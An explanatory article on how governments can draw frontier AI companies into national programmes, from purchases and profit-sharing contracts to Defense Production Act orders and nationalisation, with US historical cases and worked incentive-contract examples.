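# Partnership or compulsion: how governments bring companies into national AI programmes

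## How can a government bring companies into a national AI programme?

A national AI programme is a government-led effort to build or use advanced artificial intelligence for national purposes such as defence, intelligence or scientific research, whoever owns the companies doing the work. In the United States, private firms hold most of the capacity. A few frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, employ the specialists, control the models, and own or rent the computing power. A government that wants a programme therefore has to bring these companies in. It can pay them, offer them a share of the returns, order them to cooperate, or take them over.

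Governments have played a much smaller part in developing AI than they did in developing nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, according to Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). How a state would catch up is still an open research question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. The paper lists roughly 400 research questions, including how such a project could bring in other AI developers, American and foreign. Barnett and Scher think the project itself would be dangerous.

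### What the companies hold

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, housed in data centres that belong either to the developers or to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. A programme may therefore have to win over cloud companies as well as developers. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, gives an example of how much a cloud company can affect a developer. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, and the government then had access to the model restricted for a time.

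Staff are harder to acquire than machines, because a state can commandeer a building full of chips but the engineers who know how to use them can resign. China's government has far more coercive leverage over companies than Washington has, but the Cairo Review essay argues that a nationalised Chinese lab could still fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state computing. This is a forecast, because neither government has taken over a leading lab.

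A trained model is easier to take because it is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. A government that seized the weights and had enough chips could run the model almost at once, but the model would become outdated as other developers trained newer ones. Data is the resource that the government already partly holds. Federal agencies have scientific collections that the companies lack, while the companies have the text, code and usage records on which they train their models.

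Companies also need the government, which gives them reasons to work with it apart from profit or legal obligation. According to The Cairo Review, the labs want its support for chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights.

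### The instruments, in order of force

The mildest option is an ordinary purchase. An agency buys access to a model much as it buys laptops, and the company can refuse to sell.

In a public-private partnership, government and companies share the costs, risks and returns of a project, and the companies join by agreement. The contract usually sets each side's share. Under an incentive contract, for example, the buyer and supplier split any saving or overrun against an agreed target cost.

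A government can also become a part-owner. The US government has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and AI companies may be next. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of leading AI companies giving the government five percent of their equity (relayed in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). President Trump has called this sort of arrangement a "partnership" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). But owning shares does not by itself bring a company into a shared project, since a government can own five percent of a company that does no work for it.

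A government can compel a supplier with a priority order, which the supplier must fill before its other orders, whether or not it wants the business. In the United States this power comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first, direct the distribution of materials, services and facilities (known as allocation), and fund production. Most of its provisions lapse unless Congress renews them, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave the expiry date as 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft for a stopgap spending act, would move that date to 11 December. The president signed the stopgap act on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

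A government can go further and requisition private property, taking ownership or temporary control of it for public use and normally paying for it. The DPA once contained a requisition power, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who wanted to requisition a data centre today would need authority from another law.

Nationalisation, the transfer of a company or industry into state ownership, is the most coercive option. The Cairo Review expects that a direct takeover of a leading lab in the United States would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

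| Instrument | Who owns the company | Who decides | Who bears a loss | Who keeps the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Private owners | The company, which may refuse the sale | The company, at a fixed price | The company |
| Public-private partnership | Private owners | Both sides, within the contract | Both, in agreed shares | Both, in agreed shares |
| Minority equity stake | Mostly private owners; the state holds some shares | The company's board; the state has whatever votes its shares carry | All shareholders, the state included | All shareholders, the state included |
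| Priority order | Private owners | The state sets the order of work; the company runs the rest | Mostly the company; its other customers wait | The company, at the price of the order |
| Requisition | Private owners, but the state holds the property it took | The state, over that property | The state, plus the owner for anything that compensation leaves out | The state; the owner gets compensation |
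| Nationalisation | The state | The state | The state | The state |

These instruments overlap in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use the DPA to steer scarce computing power to a government project, preventing anyone else from training a frontier model. The companies would keep their shareholders and names, but the result could resemble nationalisation. A literal reading of the law seems to permit this, but experts dispute whether it would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The table's ownership and decision columns can therefore differ, because a state can control much that it does not own.

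### Injunction and compensation

Suppose an agency orders a developer to give up half of its computing cluster for a year, and the company challenges the order in court. The remedy it can win depends on what is wrong with the order.

A company can ask a court for an injunction, an order that stops or requires an action, if it believes that an agency had no legal power to give a government order, skipped a required procedure, or violated the company's constitutional rights. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction within days or weeks, before the case ends, if the company will probably win, if it would meanwhile suffer harm that money could not repair, and if the balance of interests, including the public's, favours a halt. The computing cluster then stays where it is during the case, which delays the programme.

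If the agency did have the power to take the cluster, the company could dispute only the compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but the payment may come years after the taking. American courts generally will not halt a lawful taking if the owner can sue for payment afterwards, so the agency would still get the cluster on time.

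The compensation may also disappoint the owner, because courts usually award the market value of what the owner lost and ignore what the government gained. If the programme used the cluster to train a model worth many times as much as the hardware, the company would have no constitutional claim to a share of that value. A company that had joined as a partner might have a claim under a well-drafted contract.

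An injunction delays a government, while compensation costs it money, and a government that believes it is in a race will mind the delay far more. A company that can obtain only compensation has little power to delay anything by suing, however good its case, so it matters a great deal which remedy the courts would offer an unwilling AI developer. Neither remedy has much effect on how well people work, since a judge who upholds the government's order cannot make the company's engineers contribute their best ideas.

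### Willing, pressed or ordered

A company participates willingly if and only if it joins by agreement, prefers the deal to no deal, and could have refused without losing anything but the deal itself. It may complain about the price and still be a willing partner, or sign cheerfully without being one.

Participation under threat can look the same on paper as voluntary participation, but the company signs because the state has announced or hinted at a penalty for refusing, such as exclusion from other government work or an order under the DPA. A company that has been ordered to take part does not need to sign anything, because the law penalises refusal. Compelled cooperation includes both cases.

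The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an example of a government threatening a company. In early 2026, Anthropic was willing to support lawful national security work with its Claude models, except for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains the DPA's part in the dispute. If Anthropic had given in and signed, it would have been participating under threat, however the contract described the arrangement.

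In other cases, it is harder to tell whether companies are taking part willingly. A 2026 executive order created a voluntary way for developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly now believe that the government expects this access. Whether participation is willing depends on what would happen to a developer that declined, and that may not be known until one does. Equity stakes raise the same question, since a company might offer shares as its part of a bargain or so that the government will leave it alone.

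A signed contract is therefore weak historical evidence that a company consented. Judging consent requires knowing what the state could have done to the company if it had refused, and whether the company knew this.

### Two calls for a Manhattan Project

American officials have twice in recent years cited the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, as a model for AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, did so in November 2024 in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as people in every cognitive domain.

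The specific actions that the Commission listed under its Manhattan Project heading combined persuasion with compulsion, but did not include taking over any company. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two grades of priority order under the DPA. The contracts would attract developers, while the rating would oblige suppliers, such as chipmakers, to serve the project first. A government can therefore use different approaches for different companies in the supply chain.

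President Trump made the same comparison a year later in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), his order of 24 November 2025 setting up an AI programme for science under the Department of Energy. The order claims the world's largest collection of scientific datasets, but it also directs the energy secretary to look for computing resources "available through industry partners". Companies can join through research agreements and prize competitions, with rules on who owns the resulting inventions, but the order does not oblige any company to take part.

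Both plans rely on developers volunteering if the terms are good enough. Developers may do so, but this needs evidence. Partners also sue, over payment or over who owns an invention, and a company under orders may obey rather than bear the cost of fighting its government. The claim to test is that companies work willingly and avoid lawsuits when a partnership lets them profit, and that compulsion does not achieve this.

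## Why have governments usually preferred partnership to ownership?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, claims that companies cooperate willingly and sue less when they can profit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a frontier AI project led by the United States, with allied governments and the leading companies as partners. The paper briefly explains why Washington would prefer this to a state-run project. The explanation relies on separate premises, some much better supported than others.

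### Belfield's premises

Belfield first argues that buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and that taking them for less would meet strong legal and political opposition. Belfield cites no source for this, but later events support the figure. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) report talk of trillion-dollar valuations when the two companies each filed to go public in June 2026. However, the price overstates the government's loss, because the government would own the companies it paid for. It would lose the interest on the money it borrowed to buy them and any value that disappeared after the sale, for example because staff left.

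Belfield also thinks the US government lacks the capacity and the habit of owning companies, having had little interest in large nationalisations for decades. This is too sweeping, because in 2008 and 2009 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and acquired a majority stake in General Motors. All three were failing, so the record supports the narrower claim that the US government avoids taking over healthy companies.

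The premise about sharing costs has the most evidence. Belfield draws on published estimates of cost trends, which imply that a single frontier training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade and the computing cluster for it about ten times as much. American governments borrowed heavily for the two world wars, and to a lesser extent for the financial crisis and COVID-19. They declined to borrow trillions for clean energy and instead used limited public money to attract private investment. Belfield expects politicians to treat AI like clean energy, especially since investors are already willing to put in tens of billions, but this is a guess about politics that a military scare could prove wrong.

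Belfield writes that a government would also want companies' "active and willing partnership", which might "stave off possible lengthy lawsuits". Letting companies profit is the most likely way to get that partnership. Belfield gives no example of a company that did poor work because the state forced it to take part, or of a lawsuit that a share of the profits prevented.

This last premise matters more than its brief treatment suggests. The price of the companies and the state's inexperience are reasons not to nationalise, but not reasons to avoid compelled cooperation, because a priority order does not require the government to buy a company or know how to run one. If companies worked just as well under orders and sued no more often, Belfield's other premises would give a government no reason not to compel them.

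### What ownership changes

Economists have a more general account of when a state should own what it uses. Real contracts don't cover every eventuality, and the owner of a facility decides whatever the contract leaves out. If a contract could cover everything, the government could give a contractor and a public employee the same instructions and get the same result. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem, with prisons as its main example.

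In the model, the manager of a facility can make two kinds of effort that no contract can specify. Effort *e* cuts costs by *c(e)* but also lowers quality by *b(e)*, as when a prison hires cheaper guards. Effort *i* improves quality, which is worth *β(i)* after expenses. The benefit to society is therefore *B₀ − b(e) + β(i)*, and the service costs *C₀ − c(e)*, where *B₀* and *C₀* are the benefit and cost of the basic service in the contract.

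A private contractor can cut costs without permission and keeps the whole saving, while the government bears the loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement, the contractor must negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, and the government can carry out part of the manager's idea under someone else. The model uses *λ*, between 0 and 1, for the part of an idea's value that depends on keeping that manager, who gets half of that part. The table gives the share of each effect that the manager has reason to care about.

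| Who runs the facility | Saving from a cost cut | Damage to quality | Gain from an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal manager | All | All | All |
| Private contractor | All | None | Half |
| Public manager | *λ*/2 | *λ*/2 | *λ*/2 |

A cost cut that saves $10 million and does $8 million of damage leaves society $2 million better off. A contractor gains the full $10 million, while a public manager, with *λ* at 0.4, gains a fifth of the net benefit, or $400,000. From a quality improvement worth $10 million, the contractor gains $5 million and the public manager $2 million. Contractors therefore cut costs too much and improve quality too little, while public managers do too little of both. If *e* is the level of cost-cutting and *i* the level of quality improvement, with a star for the ideal level, *M* for private ownership and *G* for public, then *e_G < e\* < e_M* and *i_G ≤ i_M < i\**.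 Private provision is always cheaper in the model, but its quality may be higher or lower than that of public provision.

Public ownership is better when cutting costs does almost as much harm as it saves, and either innovation matters little or public managers are nearly irreplaceable and so have strong incentives. Private ownership is better when a contract or competition can limit the harm and innovation matters a great deal. Hart and colleagues favour private ownership for weapons, because a buyer can test whether a weapon meets its specification and better designs are worth a lot. They would keep foreign policy and the armed forces under state control. A government changes its foreign policy often, and a private owner could charge for every change. A government can also dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a private army to break its contract before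 dismissing it.

India's national AI programme is a small example of the cost-cutting problem. It has arranged access to more than 18,000 AI chips owned by ten companies, and it allocates work to the lowest bidders first. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) reports critics' worry that this rewards companies for supplying old chips.

Frontier AI has features of both weapons and foreign policy. Innovation matters enormously, and a government can test how well an AI system writes code or finds software flaws. But it cannot list in advance every use it will want, and it would struggle to specify how carefully a developer should look for dangerous behaviour. The model therefore does not settle who should own a frontier developer, because the answer depends on how fully a government can write its requirements into a contract and check that they are met.

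Hart and colleagues first assume that officials act in the public interest, then consider politicians who do not. A corrupt politician privatises too much, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe for a business than for a job. A politician who hands out jobs for votes keeps too much in public ownership. The assumption that public managers are easier to replace is also open to dispute. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a later paper, instead attributes public managers' weak incentives to softer limits on their budgets.

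### The railways, 1917 to 1920

American governments have had several chances to own a strategic industry. The largest came in December 1917, when the railways could not handle wartime traffic. The companies had already reorganised their operations, partly to avoid a takeover, according to EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime*. President Wilson took control anyway and put the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of a new Railroad Administration.

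The government rented the lines without becoming their owner, according to Burns in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*. It also suspended the antitrust laws that had kept the companies from pooling their traffic, and ordered standard locomotives that any line could use. Each company would receive its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. These payments totalled just over $1 billion, according to *Financial History* (2024). McAdoo knew that the government could not direct more than two million railway workers by itself, so he adopted an organisational scheme that railway president Daniel Willard had developed earlier that year.

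After the armistice, McAdoo asked for five more years of federal control of the railways. The railway unions backed the Plumb Plan, under which the government would buy the lines and share their management with the workforce. Neither Wilson nor the general public wanted federal control to continue, according to doc.surf's online encyclopedia entry *United States Railroad Administration*. The law also favoured the owners. Congress had promised in 1918 to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty, and McAdoo's authority to spend money on improvements depended on wartime necessity, as Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* recounts. The lines went back to the companies on 1 March 1920, under a law that also allowed large increases in freight rates.

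This case weakens Belfield's point about state capacity, since a government that did not know how to run railways borrowed people and plans from the companies. It is less useful for judging whether the same approach would work for AI, because a locomotive keeps its value under a new manager. Most railway workers also could not easily find a rival railway outside federal control, whereas an AI researcher could join a foreign company or a start-up.

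### Radio, 1916 to 1919

The Navy wanted to own radio permanently. In November 1916, several federal departments proposed a bill to let government stations carry paid messages and let the Navy buy coastal stations from willing owners. The Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to go further and buy every commercial station within two years. He complained of interference between stations and duplicated effort, and thought the government had to hold the stations before the first hint of war. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), a retired Navy captain's account, describes what followed.

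The Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America, the British-controlled firm that dominated American commercial radio, led the opposition. It objected that the government would compete with private stations while setting their prices. Engineers warned that regulation would discourage invention, and most amateur associations joined them.

During the war, Daniels got much of what he wanted without the bill. The Navy took over the stations in April 1917 and then bought many of them, including Marconi's coastal stations. The purchases lost him support in Congress. At hearings in December 1918, one congressman accused him of spending public money on stations after the committee had refused to approve the purchase. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won control of both houses. On 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously set the bill aside, and the full Congress never voted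 on it. Party politics and anger at Daniels thus played a large part in the defeat, along with the economic arguments.

Most naval officers then came to favour a strong private company under American control. General Electric had spent over $1 million developing a powerful long-distance transmitter, and the British Marconi company had offered about $3 million for 24 of them and exclusive use of the design. In April 1919 two officers asked General Electric's directors to refuse the offer. The directors agreed out of patriotism but still needed a customer, since no American company could afford the transmitters. General Electric therefore planned to set up its own radio operator, and the Navy was to recommend that Congress grant the new operator a monopoly. Daniels, who still preferred public ownership, withheld his support, and General Electric went ahead without it.

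The result was the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over American Marconi's business in late 1919. Its directors had to be American citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than a fifth of its shares. At the board's invitation, the Navy sent an officer to its meetings. These details come from *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963).

General Electric was a fairly willing partner because it gave up one sale and gained a business. American Marconi was unwilling, and the government put "extensive pressure" on it to sell, according to the website United States Early Radio History. Its British parent gave way partly because it thought Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations. The government also lost influence by choosing partnership. Within 30 months General Electric's Owen Young, who chaired RCA, said he knew of no executive department that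 could speak with authority on radio, and Howeth traces the Navy's decline in radio to Daniels's refusal.

### Atomic energy, 1946 and 1954

The United States did choose state ownership for atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. The Act also barred private patents on atomic weapons and on the production of fissile material. Congress argued mainly about whether the military or civilians should be in charge. The War Department backed a bill that many scientists thought gave the military too much power, but Congress passed Senator Brien McMahon's civilian alternative. Some members of the House attacked the patent rules, but there was no serious campaign for private ownership of the bomb. The government was the only lawful customer, and it cared more about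 secrecy than price.

Even this monopoly depended on private firms. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford and Union Carbide ran the plants at Oak Ridge, both under contract, much as companies had worked for the Manhattan Project. The state owned the buildings and the product, while the companies employed most of the workers.

The prospect of nuclear electricity changed the argument over ownership, because the power would have private customers. President Eisenhower wanted a civilian industry, manufacturers and utilities wanted to enter it, and Congress was reluctant to pay for every reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under licence. Senators who favoured public power had held up the bill with days of speeches, arguing that taxpayers had paid for the technology and private utilities were about to profit from it. They wanted the Atomic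 Energy Commission to build power stations and sell the electricity itself, but the final Act kept it out of the commercial power business. The government retained ownership of the weapons and, for another ten years, of the reactor fuel.

Companies were slow to enter the nuclear industry even once they could own reactors, because no insurer would cover the full cost of a serious accident. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and promised public money for damage beyond the available private insurance. The prospect of profit had not been enough to attract companies, which also wanted the government to take the risk they could not insure.

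### Satellites, 1962

The dispute over communications satellites was the most open contest between private and government ownership. Senator Robert Kerr wanted the existing carriers, above all the telephone company AT&T, to own the system, while Senator Estes Kefauver proposed a government corporation. President Kennedy's administration took a middle position, proposing a private company owned by both the carriers and investors from outside the industry.

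Kefauver and a group of liberal Democrats objected that the public had paid for the rockets and much of the research, and that AT&T would control the results. They filibustered the administration's bill, speaking at length to prevent a vote. On 14 August 1962 the Senate voted to end the debate, the first time it had done so since 1927. Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act at the end of the month.

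The Act created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a company that could make a profit but had unusual public duties. The carriers could hold up to half of its shares, with the rest going to the public, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. NASA would launch COMSAT's satellites and charge for the service. Supporters wanted private capital and commercial experience, and a working system before the Soviet Union had one. AT&T had launched its own Telstar satellite that July, so a government corporation would have had to catch up. Frontier AI developers have a similar advantage over any new public laboratory.

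In these cases the United States kept ownership where the state was the only customer, as with the bomb, and turned to companies where private customers would pay. That fits Belfield's view of AI, which already has a large commercial market. But the claim that governments have usually preferred partnership applies better to the United States than to the world. Several European states owned their communications systems. In 1916 the president of the Institute of Radio Engineers cited them as a warning, so he was arguing against a common practice.

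### The case for public AI

Modern proposals for public ownership seldom involve taking over a company. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt University, 2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal propose that the government build its own data centres, train its own models and hire its own experts, while private companies continue to operate. They would also regulate those companies somewhat like public utilities, for instance by stopping a cloud provider from favouring its own AI business. They argue that public AI would bolster innovation, because its researchers could work on national needs without having to make money from the results. They also argue that it would make the government less dependent on private companies. A government with only a few suppliers may pay too much, or may find that a company withholds a critical service because its leaders disagree with official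 policy. They cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine.

Their argument also applies if the government keeps buying from companies. An agency that has trained a model can judge whether a contractor's price is reasonable, and a contractor that knows the agency could do the work itself is less able to overcharge. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, think the experience would also help regulators, since writing rules for AI does not teach officials how to build it. Sitaraman and Pascal add that companies invest too little in safety research. If a dangerous system appears, they would rather have accountable public employees encounter it first, inside a classified facility.

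Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers and now works in the AI infrastructure industry, argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that staffing is the biggest obstacle. To compete with industry, the government would have to pay AI researchers more than it pays the president, and then persuade them to work in a slow organisation that makes decisions by consensus. Lockwood also warns that if Congress failed to pass a budget, a public data centre's expensive chips would sit idle for days or weeks, which private shareholders would not tolerate.

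Lockwood's argument about dependence is weaker. Lockwood asks when a major technology firm has ever withheld a critical product over a political difference with the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is at least a partial answer. The company did not withdraw its models, but it refused two uses that the Pentagon wanted to keep open. Hart and colleagues described the same problem in foreign policy, where the buyer's wishes change and the owner of the asset can refuse. A government with a capable model of its own could have accepted Anthropic's refusal without losing the capability.

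The pay objection is strong against a laboratory staffed by civil servants. In the model of Hart and colleagues, an irreplaceable public manager can bargain for half the value of a good idea, and so has as much reason to improve quality as a private contractor. Civil-service pay scales rule out such a bargain. But a state can own a laboratory without putting its researchers on those scales. Lockwood, who received a salary from a contractor during a government shutdown, cites Oak Ridge and other contractor-run national laboratories as proof that partnership works. They also show that the state can own the machines while a contractor employs the researchers.

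The remaining doubt is whether a public model would be good enough. Vincent and colleagues concede that a public model risks irrelevance if it cannot compete with private ones, though it might still train officials and serve researchers. Some public projects already work on a modest scale. Japan opens a public AI computing system to researchers and companies, and the United Arab Emirates has developed a public model for Arabic speakers. Sitaraman and Parek, who describe both, accept that such projects need large, sustained public investment. They also accept that it is unclear whether the models can compete with private ones in the long run. They think buying from companies is faster but leaves the state knowing less about what it buys.

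Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, go much further. They propose that the United States nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. They think investors could do so because models cost a great deal to train and become outdated within months, while Chinese and open-source competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. Each company's research arm would become a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. The public laboratories could then publish more of their work, refuse advertising and stop duplicating one another's training runs.

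Such a rescue would avoid Belfield's objection about price, since a failed company is cheap, and would resemble the takeovers of 2008 and 2009. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had failed by early December 2026, so it remains a plan for a crisis. Its weakest point is again retaining staff. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. Most would have few better offers if the whole industry had collapsed, but if only OpenAI and Anthropic had failed, Google and Meta could hire their best researchers within weeks. The government would then have bought two companies without the people who made them valuable.

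## How does a profit-sharing contract make a company willing?

A company will join a national programme and work hard for it only if the contract meets two conditions. The participation condition is that the company expects to earn at least as much from the programme as it could by using the same people and machines elsewhere. The effort condition is that the company gains when it does more of the work the buyer cannot observe, such as putting its best engineers on the project.

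Economists write both conditions in terms of a fee *F* that may depend on the company's effort *a*. That effort has a cost *k(a)* that the company cannot bill, and the company could earn *V* from its best alternative. It joins if the expected value of *F(a) − k(a)* is at least *V*. It works harder only if doing so raises the expected fee by more than it raises *k*. A generous flat fee can therefore attract a company without giving it a reason to do more than the minimum.

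### What an order cannot obtain

Orders work best for things officials can check. A government can count chips, test whether a model runs, and penalise a supplier that delivers late. But if an order requires a model that passes a list of tests, the company can stop when the model passes, and officials will not know whether a much better one was possible.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former frontier-lab engineer who writes as jhallard argues that this problem is worse in AI than in heavy industry. A steel mill follows a known process, but no lab has a settled method for building its next model. Researchers have not written down much of what they know, and perhaps could not, so a government could seize the data, weights and training methods without acquiring that knowledge. Researchers can also resign, and in California, which does not enforce non-compete agreements, they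 can move straight to a rival.

The essay imagines a government forcing a lab to produce a version of its model without certain refusals. The lab complies, but its staff work fewer late nights, communicate more formally and spend time protecting themselves from blame, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people then leave within a month or so, probably starting with researchers who work on making models behave as intended. This scenario, including the doubled delivery time, is invented, but jhallard also gives a real example of how hard it is to acquire a team. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and it had still not caught up with the top American labs when the essay appeared.

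The Meta example is also a problem for profit-sharing, since it suggests that money alone does not produce a good lab. According to jhallard, many core researchers already have more than $10 million and care more about the mission, their standing and how interesting the work is than about another million. Staff also benefit from a fee only if the company passes some of it on. A contract that satisfies a developer's board may therefore not satisfy its researchers, who might care more about limits on how the government uses their model. Companies can also have motives other than profit. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar for its work on the Manhattan Project.

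Researchers may lose some of this bargaining power, because the labs are trying to automate their own research. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated work. The government could manage those executives much as it manages defence contractors, by replacing a chief executive or demanding board seats. It could then get more from a lab by issuing orders, because less would depend on people choosing to work hard.

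### Splitting savings and overruns

An incentive contract deals with effort by paying the company more when the project costs less:

*fee = target fee + company share × (target cost − actual cost)*

Suppose a government and a developer agree on a target cost of $1,000 million, a target fee of $80 million and a 30% company share of any saving or overrun. If the work costs $900 million, the company keeps 30% of the $100 million saving, so its fee rises to $110 million. If the work costs $1,200 million, the company bears 30% of the $200 million overrun, so its fee falls to $20 million. The table compares this with a fee set at 8% of whatever the company spends.

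| Actual cost ($ million) | Fee with a 30% share | Government's total payment with a 30% share | Fee at 8% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 110 | 1,010 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 1,080 | 80 |
| 1,200 | 20 | 1,220 | 96 |

With the percentage fee, the company earns $24 million more if it spends $1,200 million than if it spends $900 million. US law forbids federal agencies from signing such contracts. A flat fee of $80 million would remove the reward for waste, but the company would gain nothing by saving money.

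The size of the company's share determines which cost-saving efforts are worth its while. Suppose the company could save the project $10 million by moving a team of engineers from a commercial product, at a loss of $4 million in other business. With a 30% share of the saving, it would gain $3 million and lose $4 million, so it would leave the team where it was. With a 50% share, it would gain $5 million, so it would move the team. Under a fixed price, the company would keep the whole saving, so it would make every move that saved more than it cost.

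A larger share also means more risk. Under a fixed price, a $200 million overrun would turn the $80 million fee into a loss of $120 million. With a 30% share, the fee would fall to zero only if the cost reached about $1,267 million. Nobody can predict the cost of frontier AI research very well, so a developer would probably want a small share of any overrun, or a higher fee for accepting a large share.

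A government also wants more than low cost. As in the model of Hart and colleagues, a company that profits from savings has a reason to make cuts that damage quality, for example in safety testing. The government can pay a bonus for good performance, but only for performance it can measure. Officials can see benchmark scores, compliance checklists and audit trails, as jhallard points out, but will struggle to judge how quickly a lab is improving or who will be ahead in six months. If the bonus depends on what officials can see, a lab may concentrate on that.

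### When the company has a better offer

Suppose the same staff could earn the company $150 million from commercial customers. If both sides expect the government project to cost exactly $1,000 million, the company would give up $150 million to earn $80 million, so it would refuse. Only companies with less profitable alternatives would accept, and those are unlikely to be the best companies.

The simplest solution is to raise the target fee to $150 million. The company then earns $70 million more whatever the work costs, and its reward for saving money stays the same. The government could instead leave the target fee at $80 million and raise the target cost to about $1,233 million. If the work still cost $1,000 million, the company would get 30% of the $233 million difference, bringing its fee to $150 million.

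These two contracts pay the same fee at every actual cost, but the second appears to reward a saving of $233 million that nobody made. A company therefore has a reason to exaggerate its expected costs when it negotiates the target, and a government that knows less about the work may not notice.

Raising the company's share does not help if both sides expect to meet the target, because there would be no saving to divide. If the company expected to finish at $900 million, a 70% share would bring its fee to $150 million, but the same share would mean a loss of $60 million if the cost reached $1,200 million.

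The government could also make refusing more expensive. If it threatened to cancel other contracts that earn the company $70 million, the alternative would be worth only $80 million and the company might accept the original fee, but it would be participating under threat. A government that compels a company can still reward effort by combining an order with an incentive fee.

### A price floor for MP Materials

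The US government had trouble getting companies to invest in rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. China makes about 90% of the world's high-performance rare-earth magnets. MP Materials owns the only operating rare-earth mine in the United States, at Mountain Pass in California. In 2024 it received an average of $51 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), the main magnet ingredient, while the oxide cost it an estimated $50 to $60 a kilogram to produce. These figures come from *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025). Few companies would have built a large magnet factory at those margins.

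In July 2025 the Pentagon promised MP a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for NdPr for ten years. If the market price is $60, the Pentagon pays the other $50. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy* explains that this is meant to give MP predictable revenue even if world prices fall. The payment depends on a market benchmark, so MP keeps the savings if it cuts its costs. It expects to produce NdPr for $40 a kilogram at full capacity.

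The Pentagon also agreed to ensure that MP can sell every magnet from a new factory for ten years, in return for a share of the profits. Kannan and colleagues measure these profits as EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). The Pentagon receives the first $30 million above $140 million a year, and half of everything above $170 million. If EBITDA were $200 million, the Pentagon would receive $45 million and MP would keep $155 million.

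According to MP Materials' *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, the Pentagon also guarantees that the new factory will generate at least $140 million of EBITDA a year, an amount that rises over time. The initial $140 million matches the lower profit-sharing threshold. If both terms apply to the factory's earnings, as the matching figures suggest, the Pentagon makes up any shortfall below $140 million and takes the next $30 million, so MP gains nothing by raising earnings from $100 million to $170 million. The factory deal therefore gives MP a strong reason to participate but a weak one to work efficiently, unless other terms control its costs. The price floor gives MP more reason to be efficient, because MP benefits from every dollar it saves at the mine.

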